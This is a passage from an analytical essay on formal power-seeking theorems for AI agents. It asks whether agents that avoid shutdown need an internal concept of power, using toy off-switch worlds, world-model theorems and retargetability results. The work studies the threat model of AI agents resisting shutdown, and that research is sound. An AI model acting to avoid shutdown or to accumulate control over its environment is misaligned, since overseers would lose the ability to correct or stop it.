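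A system has a **concept of control** if it has an internal quantity that stands for how much it could do from a state, and it uses this quantity to choose actions. Researchers have built simple versions, such as empowerment, which Turner and colleagues compare with POWER. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe a set number of steps later. In a world without chance, that is the logarithm of the number of observable states the agent can reach in that time. Measured one step ahead, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, at the junction and 0 at "off". An agent that maximises empowerment goes to the junction whatever the rewards are. Turner and colleagues also cite game experiments in which agents that minimise a human player's empowerment behave as adversaries and agents that increase it are helpful.

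Carlsmith's strategic awareness is close to this but more demanding. By his definition, a system has it if the models it uses to plan represent, with reasonable accuracy, the causal effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. A game character that maximises empowerment represents its control as a number, but it has no model of governments, bank accounts or the people who could switch it off, and it may not plan far enough ahead for one to be useful.

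### Moving the off-switch

These four systems behave identically in the four-ending world, but changing that world can show which is which. Suppose that at the start, "left" leads to "off" and "right" leads to the junction. After each system has settled on going right, a researcher swaps the two destinations. The rewards stay the same (0.6 per step at "off" and 0.9 at A), and the researcher restarts the system after every run.

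The card still has "right" written on it, so the system walks into "off" on every run.

A Q-learner that goes on learning starts with 5.4 for left and 7.29 for right. If each update moves a number a tenth of the way towards its target, the first shutdown lowers the number for right to about 7.10. Further shutdowns bring it closer to 5.4 but never below, so a learner that always picks the higher number will go right forever. To change course, it has to try left now and then. One such try raises the number for left to about 5.59. The learner then switches to left once it has gone right a total of 22 times since the swap, so its avoidance does adapt, but only after repeated shutdowns.

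The planner needs only a correct map. Once its map includes the swap, it calculates 5.4 for right and 7.29 for left, and goes left without having experienced a shutdown by the new route. The empowerment-maximising agent does the same if it has the same map.

To separate those two systems, the researcher has to change the number of options instead. Suppose the researcher sets the reward at A to 0.65. The planner then values the junction at about 5.27 and "off" still at 5.4, so it chooses "off". Adding ten more endings beyond the junction, each with a reward of 0.1, doesn't change this choice, because the planner counts only the best ending. But a system that adds a bonus for having options to its reward total would value the junction more with each new ending, and with a large enough bonus it would switch to the junction.

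| System | Destinations swapped | Poor endings added beyond the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted table | Keeps walking into "off" | No change |
| Values, still learning | Adapts after repeated shutdowns | No change in its preference |
| Model with an "off" state | Adapts once the map is correct | No change |
| Concept of control | Adapts once the map is correct | Values the junction more |

Shea proposes a related test for what an internal state represents. A condition is a good candidate if strengthening the state's match with it improves the system's performance the most and weakening that match does the most damage. For example, if the number a planner stores for the junction tracked the best available reward more closely, the planner would get more reward. If the number tracked the count of endings instead, the planner would go to the junction even when "off" gave the most reward, and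 so would get less. By this test, reward is a much better candidate than options for what the number represents. Shea calls the test fallible because backup mechanisms, among other things, can hide the effect.

Moving the off-switch to see whether a robot still avoids it can mislead too. A plant root grows towards water by following differences in moisture at its own surface. If a gardener moves the water, the root changes direction, so it passes a version of the test. Yet Shea denies that it represents where the water is, because its growth depends only on conditions at the root itself. Similarly, a robot that steers away from red lights would avoid an off-switch with a red light wherever an engineer put it. To rule this out, the engineer would also have to put the red light on something harmless and see whether the robot still avoided it. Passing the test by using several independent cues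 is stronger evidence of representation. Shea suggests that a flower that closes at night in response to temperature alone need not represent anything, while one that responds to both temperature and light might represent that it is evening.

Failing the test is just as hard to interpret. A planner with an outdated map walks into the moved switch even if it represents shutdown routes in detail. If "off" has the highest reward, a system with full strategic awareness may shut itself down on purpose. The test is informative only when avoiding shutdown leads to higher reward and the system can find out that the switch has moved.

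### POWER belongs to the analyst's description

Premise 2 was that the procedure behind an optimal policy has no term for power. The definitions support this. Whether a policy is optimal depends on the environment, one reward function and a discount rate. POWER also depends on the researcher's choice of distribution 𝒟, which does not affect how the agent acts.

Even the proof that far-sighted agents tend to avoid shutdown doesn't require POWER. Corollary 6.14 follows from comparing the places where an agent can end up. Turner and colleagues derive their result about POWER from the same kind of symmetry. Both results follow when one set of options in an environment contains a copy of another, but neither is a premise for the other.

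Agents that have to act before they know their goal are an exception. Suppose the goal-conditioned agent has to choose between "off" and the junction, and learns only on arrival which of the four endings is rewarded. Its best option is to compare the averages, 2.5 and 6.75, and go to the junction. These averages are POWER before the small correction and the rescaling. The quantity that measures options also determines the choice here, so the agent meets Shea's requirement of use. It's hard to say whether the number represents expected reward or the ability to achieve many goals, because they are the same for this agent. Premise 2 is therefore true of an agent with a known reward function, but an agent that is uncertain about its future goals, and works out the best action by averaging, has something very like a term for power.

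Premise 2 also leaves out how a system finds the optimal policy. "Add up the discounted reward and take the largest total" only specifies which policy is optimal. A system could use Q-learning or planning, or it might first look for states that are useful for many purposes and then choose among the routes through them. Turner and colleagues cite an algorithm of roughly this kind, which finds bottleneck states and navigates towards them. The formula would be equally true of such a system if it arrived at the optimal policy.

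### When more power is a detour

Optimal policies don't always take the action that leads to more POWER, as they would if they were secretly pursuing power. Turner and colleagues prove this in their Appendix B with the small environment described earlier, where the action leading to less POWER is optimal more often.

Turner gives an example with the same structure in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a blog post from late 2019. A school leaver can go to college, which opens two careers, or to trade school, which opens a third. Trade school graduates can still go to college. Suppose each career pays a constant reward drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and studying pays nothing. For a very far-sighted person, the POWER at trade school is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws, because all three careers are still reachable. The POWER at college is 2/3, because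 only two are. But going straight to college is optimal with probability 2/3, because the best career is one of the two college careers two times in three, and trade school would then only delay it.

The two measures differ because POWER accounts for how much better an option is, while the probability reflects only how often it is better. When a college career is best, choosing college saves only one step of delay, which hardly matters to a far-sighted person. When the trade is best, trade school is better by the whole gap between the best career and the next best, which averages 1/4 per step. The trade is best one time in three, so trade school's average advantage is 1/12, the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. Turner and colleagues describe the same contrast as one between the median and the mean.

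The example in Appendix B also rules out the weaker claim about "most" reward functions. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, shuffling the states leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. The action with more POWER would then "tend to" be optimal only if it were optimal at least as often as the other action for that one member, but in the example it is optimal half as often.

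Turner had earlier hoped for a closer connection. The late-2019 post corrects a previous one, *Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs*, after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with his interpretation of one of its theorems. The theorem divided a state's POWER into contributions from the courses of action open to the agent. As a commenter on the correction explains, it proved that if one set of courses contributes 2K times as much as another, the optimal course is at least K times as likely to be in the first set as in the second. This looks like a proof that optimal agents tend to go where they have more power.

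The trouble is that working out a contribution requires already knowing how often each ending is optimal. In the four-ending world, with uniform rewards and a perfectly far-sighted agent, the start has POWER 4/5. Each ending is optimal a quarter of the time, so each contributes 1/5, which gives 3/5 for staying on and 1/5 for "off". From this ratio of 3, the theorem implies that staying on is at least 1.5 times as likely to be optimal. That is correct, since it is three times as likely. Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological", because both sides depend on the same quantity, and said he would soften the language of the earlier post. He gave up the interpretation, though none of the proofs was known to be wrong. He wrote that the college example ends any hope of a theorem that agents simply seek out the future states with the most power. A December 2020 rewrite of the earlier post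 replaced "Provably" in the title with "Often".

Turner still thought there was a good chance of proving that, from a given starting point, agents tend to move towards states with more control. Appendix B shows that this is false without further conditions on the environment. The counterexample helps with the question of representation because an agent that aims at POWER always begins with trade school, while an optimal policy, which only maximises reward, usually doesn't.

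### "Not specified" and "absent"

Premise 2 still holds for agents with a known reward function, but how much it supports step 3 depends on how strongly we interpret "does not require".

A sorting program meets its specification if it returns its list in order. Many sorting programs do this by comparing items, but some sort whole numbers by counting how often each one occurs, without comparing any two. We therefore can't infer a program's method from the fact that it meets the specification. Optimality is a specification in the same sense. The theorems cover every system whose policy is optimal, including the card, the planner, and a schemer with a detailed theory of human politics whose goal happens to make the same actions best. They restrict what these systems do, but not how they do it.

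If step 3 means that some system can avoid shutdown and keep its options open without representing either, it is true, and the two-entry card proves it. The theorems also show that, in suitable environments, the same behaviour is optimal for most reward functions. If step 3 means that power-seeking systems generally don't represent power, or that a capable one probably wouldn't, the theorems don't support it. Power does not appear in the specification, but finding out whether a given machine represents it requires examining the machine or running experiments like moving the switch.

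The card also works because its world is tiny and never changes. A system that has to reach many different goals may need a model of its environment, and some researchers have proofs to that effect. These proofs bear on whether a capable system, and not just some system, can seek power without representing it.

Limits on planning give a further reason for doubt. An optimal policy already accounts for everything that could follow from an action, so it doesn't need a rough measure of how promising a state is. A real planner can look only so far ahead. Replying to a reader of his 2019 post, Turner agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead. Such an agent could do better by keeping an internal estimate of how much each state would let it do later and steering towards states with high estimates. That estimate is a concept of control, and the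 theorems leave it out because they assume away the limit on planning that makes it useful.

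## The objection that optimality presupposes a complete model of the environment

Turner and colleagues define optimal policies using the true transition function, which gives the probability of every result of every action. Swapping the destinations of "left" and "right" in the four-ending world therefore changes the optimal policy immediately, before the agent has experienced any shutdown under the new arrangement. The uncertainty they consider is about the reward, as when someone deploys a system "in a known environment" without knowing exactly what reward function it will have.

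A critic of step 3 can build on this. The theorist specifies from the start that "left" leads to a state with no exit, and uses that fact to work out the optimal policy. On the critic's view, this is the only reason an optimal agent seems not to need knowledge of shutdown. To act like an optimal policy in a large world, a real machine would have to learn what its actions lead to, including which ones switch it off, and it would naturally keep that knowledge in a model of the environment. The critic concludes that the theorems describe only what a machine with perfect knowledge would do, so they are no evidence that a machine could avoid shutdown without representing it.

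The critic is right about the definition. Whether the conclusion follows depends on where the knowledge has to be.

### Where the knowledge can sit

A locksmith needs to know the heights of a lock's pins to specify which key opens it, but someone with access to the lock can make that key without knowing them, by filing a blank until it turns. The finished key matches the pins, so anyone who measured it could work out their heights, but the key isn't a description of the lock.

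Knowledge about shutdown can be in the theorist's description of the environment, in the process that selects the policy, or in the policy itself. The objection is right that the description must include this knowledge, because nobody can work out which policy is optimal without the transition function, but the description doesn't influence the machine.

The process that selects the policy does need information about the environment, or nothing would make the policy suit this environment better than any other. It can get that information from a model, as a planner does, or by running the policy in the world and responding to the reward. The second method is in the spirit of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that the world is its own best model. The objection therefore shows that the process needs the information, but not that it has to store it as a model.

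Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much information an optimal policy contains about its environment. They imagine an observer who knows how many states and actions the environment has but regards every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. They prove that when this observer learns which policy is optimal for a given reward function, the number of bits gained always equals the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions, as long as the reward isn't the same everywhere. The proof uses a symmetry much like the one behind the power-seeking theorems. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments.

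An optimal policy gives little information about its environment. Describing an environment with 20 states and 5 actions takes 1,900 independent probabilities, while the optimal policy supplies about 46 bits, roughly the storage needed for six letters of text.

That formula assumes that any action might lead anywhere, so it doesn't apply to the four-ending world, where every action has only one possible result. But there we can count the possibilities directly. Suppose an observer knows the general layout but not which of the two buttons at the start leads to the junction, or which of the three buttons at the junction leads to which ending. There are then 12 possible wirings. The optimal policy on the card names one button at the start and one at the junction. An observer who knows the rewards can use it to narrow the 12 wirings to two, because the remaining junction buttons could lead to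 B and C in either order. An observer who doesn't know the rewards learns much less, because "right" might lead to the junction or to an "off" state that happens to have a high reward. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 0.9, a guess that it leads to the junction would be correct 72.5% of the time.

So the policy does contain traces of the environment, as the critic would expect. But for one goal in a small world, these traces fall well short of a model, and no part of the system uses them as information about shutdown.

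### Two endings hidden among 10^(10^10) actions

Turner and colleagues address part of the objection in Appendix C of their paper, where they define the version of POWER for limited agents. The environment they use there has five endings, two of them nearly impossible to find, and it shows how incomplete knowledge affects the theorems.

From the start state, half of the 10^(10^10) actions lead to one intermediate state, the left hall, and half to another, the right hall. In the left hall, half of the actions lead to one ending and half to a second. In the right hall, one action leads to a third ending, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. An agent that had tried a billion actions per second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27, so it would almost certainly not have found the third or fourth ending.

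Turner and colleagues write pol for the function that gives this agent's policy for each reward function and discount rate, and pol₁, pol₂ and pol₃ for its three stages of knowledge. Attainable POWER at the start rises at each stage. For a far-sighted agent and independent uniform rewards, the two halls compare as follows:

| What the agent knows | POWER in the left hall | POWER in the right hall | Probability that it goes right |
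|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pol₁) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The three easy endings (pol₂) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Everything (pol₃) | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |

Learning the last two routes reverses both comparisons. The theorems imply that the right hall offers more POWER and that optimal policies tend to go there, because it has more endings. But an agent with partial knowledge has more attainable POWER on the left and usually goes there. Suppose the left hall stood for switching off, with the machine coming to rest in one of two positions. This agent would then usually shut itself down in an environment where optimal policies tend to stay on. The critic is therefore right that agents that know less need not share the tendencies of optimal policies.

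Appendix C leaves open what form the knowledge has to take. The model-based agent in the example builds its model from experience in a simulator. But pol only has to be a function from reward functions to policies, so a huge lookup table listing a policy for each reward function would satisfy the definition.

### Trial and error, and what it needs

Trial and error can put the necessary information into a policy without anyone building a model of the environment. In the four-ending world, the Q-learner first reaches A by accident and collects 0.9 per step there, which raises the number it stores for staying at A. On a later run, that higher number raises the one for the junction button that leads to A, and on a run after that, the button's number raises the one for "right" at the start. The number for "right" ends up combining the delay, the discounting and the reward at A, but the learner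 can't recover any of these from it. The consequences of shutdown affect the policy in the same way, through the number for "left".

This works only if the consequences occur often enough in training. Suppose all the numbers start at zero and the learner always takes the action with the highest number. As soon as the number for "left" rises above zero while the number for "right" is still zero, the learner goes to "off" on every later run and never finds out what lies beyond the junction. It has to try other actions now and then, as the agent in Appendix C does when it acts at random.

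Rare consequences are a harder problem. If a shortcut leads to shutdown one time in a thousand, and the learner takes it a thousand times in training, there is a 37% chance that it never experiences the shutdown. In that case, it learns the same numbers as it would if the shortcut were safe. A planner whose engineers had included the risk in its model would take it into account from the start.

Permanent shutdown also raises a practical difficulty, because a machine can't learn from being switched off if it is never switched on again. During training, a person or program has to restart it after each run, so "off" is permanent only within a run.

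Under these conditions, the reply answers the critic's claim that knowledge of the environment must take the form of a model. But the reply relies on repetition, and a system that can do much in the wider world will meet many situations and goals it never practised. Some recent theorems concern what such a system must have learned.

### Coping with changed conditions

The theorems share a method. A researcher gives an agent a long series of slightly different problems, notes where its choice changes, and uses that point to calculate how the environment works. If the calculation is certain to succeed for every sufficiently competent agent, every such agent's policy contains that information about the environment.

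*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) applies this to an agent that makes a single decision after observing some of its surroundings. The surroundings form a causal network, made up of variables, arrows showing which variables affect which, and the probabilities involved. The agent must decide well after many kinds of change to these variables, such as someone setting one of them to a fixed value, either with certainty or with some probability. It knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain.

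The researcher can work out a probability from the agent's guesses. Suppose a lamp is on 80% of the time, and the agent scores a point for guessing correctly whether it is on. The agent knows this figure but the researcher doesn't. The researcher announces that, with probability q, someone has switched the lamp off, and that otherwise no one has touched it. The lamp is then on with probability 0.8 × (1 − q). The agent should guess "on" only while this is above 1/2, so its guess changes at q = 0.375. From that number alone, the researcher can solve p × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5, where p is the original probability that the lamp is on, and find that p = 0.8. To learn whether some other variable affects the lamp, the researcher can force that variable to a value and see whether the guess changes at a different q.

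Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, if an agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions reveal the entire network of variables that influence its score, including ones it can't observe. If the agent only comes within some margin of the best score, a researcher can still recover an approximate network. The network's errors grow in proportion to the margin when the margin is small, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct network is enough to decide well after such changes.

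In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received a particular treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to see how their symptoms now relate to their risks. To judge the risks well from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

Richens and Everitt's theorems assume that the agent's decision does not influence the part of the environment that determines its score. Guessing about a lamp meets this condition, but avoiding shutdown doesn't, since its purpose is to change what happens next. They say that Markov decision processes fall outside their theorems for this reason. They expect the result can be extended, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper whose title claims such an extension.

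### Pursuing many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change the world. The environment is an MDP without a reward function. The agent receives as input a goal that specifies what should happen and in what order, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another. A goal may also offer a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ is competent up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability possible.

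Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a button opens a door. The researcher gives the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. If it starts with action L, the door must open at most k times in the agent's next ten presses of the button. If it starts with action R, the door must open more than k times. The agent must choose between L and R before it presses the button.

If the button works 30% of the time, the probability of at most two openings is 38% and the probability of at most three is 65%. An optimal agent therefore starts with R when k is 0, 1 or 2, and with L when k is 3 or more. From the change between k = 2 and k = 3, the researcher can infer that the button works between about 26% and 35% of the time, without watching any presses. Goals with more presses narrow the range.

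Their first theorem applies this to every action in every state. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ the researcher's estimate of it, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth if the agent is competent up to depth 101, and within about 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that fails most of the time must contain an accurate model if its failure rate stays below 1 on long enough goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, meaning that an agent may have learned without building a model on purpose, but if it can handle a wide range of long tasks, its policy contains a model anyway.

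They also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every level of training, the agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and that error shrank as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

Later work weakens the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to agents that see only part of their environment. His proof also needs far fewer goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only good average performance over the test goals, whereas Richens and colleagues assume a minimum level of competence on each one. He shows that an agent that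 sees only part of its environment must have a memory that separates situations with different prospects, though its choices may no longer reveal the underlying transition probabilities.

### Agents and facts that the proofs leave out

Short-sighted agents can do without a model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent handles only goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, it may be impossible to infer anything definite about any transition probability from its policy, even if the agent is optimal at all of those goals. This exception doesn't help step 3. In the four-ending world, an agent with a discount rate of 0 prefers staying on for only half of the reward functions, so such agents have no tendency to avoid shutdown.

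The theorems about world models also don't cover worlds with permanent shutdown. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, because their proof needs the agent to be able to return to the same button and press it repeatedly. An agent can press a button that switches it off permanently only once. Nayebi and Cifuentes keep this assumption when the agent sees its whole environment. The theorem about avoiding shutdown requires a state the agent can't leave, which the theorems about world models rule out, so no environment satisfies both.

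This may be a limit of the proofs more than of the idea behind them. Suppose an agent in the four-ending world can reach any ending on request. For "off" it presses left. For A, B and C it presses right and then a different button each time. An observer who knows that each button always does the same thing can work out the entire wiring from these choices, leaving only one of the 12 possibilities, even though "off" is permanent.

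Even when the theorem applies, an agent may not represent rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent could therefore be competent at that depth without having learned that the transition can happen. If the transition is an accidental shutdown, the theorem leaves open whether the agent contains any information about it.

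The agent may also not know what causes what. Suppose a red lamp always lights up when the power fails. The transition probabilities are the same whether the lamp's circuit cuts the power or the power failure triggers the lamp. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue any goal in an unchanged environment without knowing which is true, but must know which is true to cope with changes to the environment, such as somebody disconnecting the lamp. Adapting to a changed environment therefore takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

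### Narrow skill and broad competence

These results leave a defender of step 3 with a dilemma. A policy that does one job in a small, stable world can lack a model, as the card and the Q-learner do. But Turner and colleagues chose optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents. In an environment large and changeable enough for power-seeking to be a worry, such a narrow policy would be far from optimal, so the theorems would not apply to it. A system competent enough for the theorems to be a reasonable approximation would probably have to handle many goals and unfamiliar conditions, and then it may have to contain a model, including of the actions that lead to its shutdown.

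There is a third option, because an optimal policy need only be optimal for one reward function. An agent could in principle act perfectly for one goal throughout a vast environment and be useless for any other. The theorems about world models would not apply to it, and by Harwood and colleagues' count it would typically contain only a small part of the information in a full model.

It is hard to see how any training process could produce such an agent. A table needs an entry for every state, and no learner visits more than a tiny fraction of the states of a large world. The agent would have to act well in states it had never seen, which requires some grasp of how the world works. Neither pair of theorems shows how much a single goal requires. Such an agent is therefore logically possible, but developers shouldn't expect capable systems to work this way. Turner and Tadepalli's later theorem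 supports step 3 in a different way, because it doesn't assume optimality and so doesn't assume that the agent always has the right answers.

### A map without a concept of power

Even if every capable agent contains a model of its environment, it doesn't follow that these agents represent power. The models in these theorems are lists of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each outcome one step after an action. By the standard taken from Shea, an internal state must also function as a stand-in for what it represents. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, and that the theorem supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

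The agent that can reach all four endings could be a table with one line for each combination of goal and state. An observer could work out from the table where every button leads, but the agent doesn't use it as a map. If someone swapped the two buttons at the start, a planner would correct its record of where they lead, and its behaviour would change for all four goals at once. The table would have to relearn its first move for each goal separately, because its entries for different goals aren't connected.

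A researcher could calculate the POWER of every state from the recovered probabilities, but nothing requires the agent to do so. Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test. The goals in these proofs are fixed instructions, such as reaching one state and then another, and an agent can carry out all of them without comparing how many options two states leave open.

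Tasks in which the agent must act before knowing its goal, like the earlier choice between "off" and the junction, would test for it. An assistant would face such tasks all the time if its training score depended on a series of instructions and it received each one only after finishing the one before.

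## Retargetable decision-makers: the result without optimality

An optimal agent takes the best ending it can reach, and the objection was that identifying that ending requires a complete model of the environment. Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. The earlier proof swapped the rewards of "off" and A, and required only that the agent's choice change when the rewards did. Maximising reward guarantees this, but so do many cruder ways of choosing, and the same counting argument applies to them.

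### Retargeting a choice

The example is the small Pac-Man world, whose three endings are the ghost, the cherry and the apple. An adjustable parameter θ affects what Pac-Man does. It could be a list of utilities, one for each ending, or a single number. Let f(X | θ) be the probability that he ends up in the set X when the parameter is θ. Let K be the set containing only the ghost, and L the set of the two fruits.

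The function f is simply retargetable from K to L if there is a single permutation φ such that f(K | φ·θ) < f(L | φ·θ) whenever f(K | θ) > f(L | θ). Turner and Tadepalli prove that f(L | θ) ≥most f(K | θ) for every such f, by pairing up parameters as in the earlier proof.

A stronger property gives a stronger majority. The function is n-fold retargetable if, for each orbit, there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

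1. Each of them turns every parameter in the orbit that favours K into one that favours L.
2. The shuffled parameters are still among those the decision-maker can have.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different ones.

Their main theorem (Theorem 3.6) is that, under these conditions, every orbit has at least n times as many parameters that favour L as favour K. To prove this, suppose m parameters in an orbit favour K. By conditions 1 and 2, each of the n permutations carries them to m different parameters that favour L. By condition 3, these n groups of m don't overlap, so at least n × m parameters in the orbit favour L.

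The table shows every way to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings, and what three decision-makers do in each case. The maximiser picks the ending with the highest utility, the minimiser picks the one with the lowest, and the satisficer picks at random among endings with a utility of at least 3.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser ends at | Minimiser ends at | Satisficer's chance of the ghost |
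|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | Apple | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | Cherry | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Apple | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Cherry | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Ghost | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Ghost | 0 |

The maximiser dies in the top two rows. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's turns those rows into two of the other four, and swapping it with the apple's turns them into the remaining two. The maximiser is therefore two-fold retargetable, and it survives in four of the six rows.

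Condition 3 is easy to overlook, and Turner and Tadepalli give an example where it fails. The parameter is an ordering of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and Pac-Man dies whenever it is an odd number of swaps away from 1, 2, 3. Any single swap then saves him, so both exchanges always work. But he dies in three of the six orderings and survives in the other three, because different swaps lead to the same safe orderings. Two permutations that work don't guarantee a two-to-one majority unless they send the fatal parameters to sets that don't overlap.

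### Which decision-makers qualify

The maximiser is the familiar case. Turner and Tadepalli also go through some that nobody would call rational.

One decision-maker ignores the parameter and picks an ending uniformly at random. It ends at a fruit two times in three for every θ, so it never favours the ghost. The definition only restricts parameters that favour K, and there are none here, so the random picker satisfies it trivially. A Pac-Man who always goes for the cherry, whatever his parameter, counts as retargetable for the same reason. The definition only excludes systems that favour K and can't be redirected away from it, although the word "retargetable" suggests a system that its designers can redirect.

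Another decider takes a whole number from 1 to 6, goes to the ghost on a 1 and survives on any other number. Swapping 1 with each of the other five numbers makes it five-fold retargetable. The "stubborn" decider is not retargetable because it goes to the ghost regardless of θ, so every parameter favours K and no permutation changes that.

The number rule shows that the theorem alone does not link a decision-maker's tendencies to the number of options. Suppose Pac-Man survives only on a 1 and dies on the other five numbers. This rule is five-fold retargetable from the fruits to the ghost, so by the same theorem Pac-Man tends to die, even though the fruits still outnumber the ghost. Linking the tendency to the number of options requires a further result that shows which decision rules are easier to retarget towards larger sets.

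Turner and Tadepalli prove a retargetability theorem for every rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. Suppose L contains n copies of K, meaning that n different swaps each turn K into a separate part of L without disturbing the other copies or changing the overall menu. Then at least n times as many utility functions in each orbit favour L as favour K. The theorem covers maximisers, minimisers and satisficers, as well as agents that choose better options with exponentially higher probability, agents that take the best of a few randomly drawn options, and agents that draw at random from, say, the top tenth of options.

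For optimal policies, this replaces the earlier "at least half" with a specific ratio. If an agent can reach k "off" states and at least n × k other states in which it can stay for ever, then in each orbit, average-optimal policies avoid "off" for at least n times as many members as they choose it for. That gives the three-to-one majority in the four-ending world. The theorem covers only whole-number ratios. With two ways to be off and three to stay on, it guarantees only a one-to-one ratio, though Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the true ratio is three to two.

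All of these rules distinguish between endings only by their utilities. If the ghost and the cherry swap utilities, they also swap their chances of being selected. The table's six rows shuffle the utilities among the two fruits and the ghost, so each ending is equally likely on average. The maximiser, the minimiser, the satisficer and the random picker therefore each die one time in three.

This matters for satisficing, which seems to make an agent less extreme because an agent content with any acceptable outcome has less reason to pursue the last bit of utility. The satisficer in the table still never favours the ghost, since it tosses a coin in four rows and survives for certain in the other two. A satisficer that chose the ghost whenever the ghost was acceptable would die in four of the six rows, but it would be treating the ghost unlike any other ending. So a designer can remove the tendency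 to avoid shutdown, but only with a rule that singles out shutdown. The tendency itself needs no such distinction, which fits the idea that a system can have it without representing shutdown as anything special.

### Almost optimal is a weaker case than it sounds

Turner's dissertation relaxes the optimality assumption in the original theorems by allowing small mistakes. He calls a policy ε-optimal if, from every state, its average reward per step is within ε of the best possible (the average is discounted when γ is below 1). He proves that the POWER an agent can attain with such policies is at most ε below what it can attain with optimal ones. In the four-ending world with uniform rewards, the junction has POWER 3/4 and "off" has 1/2, so the junction still offers more POWER to any agent with ε below 1/4. More generally, he proves that a strict difference in POWER remains if ε is small enough.

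This ranks states, but the agent's choices can still go the other way. Take a perfectly far-sighted agent that switches itself off whenever doing so loses at most ε reward per step. With ε = 0.1, it switches off for 35% of uniformly drawn reward functions, compared with 25% for an optimal agent. With ε at about 0.25, it switches off for half of them. If a reward function's rewards all lie within ε of each other, the agent switches off for every reward function in its orbit. So no fixed ε above zero can guarantee that the agent stays on for most reward functions in every orbit. Turner remarks that ε may have to be extremely small, that these results don't seem very interesting in practice, and that abandoning optimality is the more practical extension.

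Turner and Tadepalli conjecture a link between the two approaches. They expect that if a decision procedure becomes more like a retargetable one the longer it runs, it will show the same tendency after some finite time, "under rather mild conditions". Their example is value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly improves its estimates of each state's value and eventually finds an optimal policy. The four-ending world shows that the conditions can't be too mild. For any six different rewards, the optimal choice eventually becomes the average-optimal one as γ approaches 1. But at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, the tendency fails in some orbit, as the widely spaced penalties showed. A sequence of decision-makers can therefore approach one that has the tendency without any member having it in every orbit.

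### First moves in Montezuma's Revenge

To examine whether retargetability applies to learning algorithms, Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure while avoiding deadly traps. Points are rare, so the game is notoriously hard for reinforcement learning.

The analysis begins with the player's first move, which can be up, down, left, right or a jump. Let K be "down" and let L be the other four moves. If each first move has its own reward and the player takes the move with the highest reward, swapping the reward for "down" with each of the others gives four-fold retargetability, so at least four times as many reward functions favour some other move as favour "down".

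The same holds for a simple learner that gets 100 trials at the first move. It usually repeats the best move so far, but with probability ε (here the exploration rate, unrelated to Turner's margin) it tries another, and after the trials it settles on the move with the highest estimated reward. Turner and Tadepalli prove that it finds the best move with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^T after T trials, and they derive four-fold retargetability from this. Their proof treats that probability as roughly 1. With ε = 0.2 and 100 trials the bound is 99.4%, which is close enough. With ε = 0.01 it is only 22%, so the argument needs a fair amount of exploration even in a world with five buttons.

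A learner can favour the larger set of first moves without tending to keep its options open. Suppose every move except "down" kills the player. If the rewards attach to moves, the learner still tends to choose one of the other four and dies. If they attach to later situations, most reward functions make it optimal to go down and live. The same theorem therefore predicts opposite behaviour depending on whether the parameter describes rewards for moves or for later situations. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying, but also less useful to anyone building a system.

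### Leaving the first room

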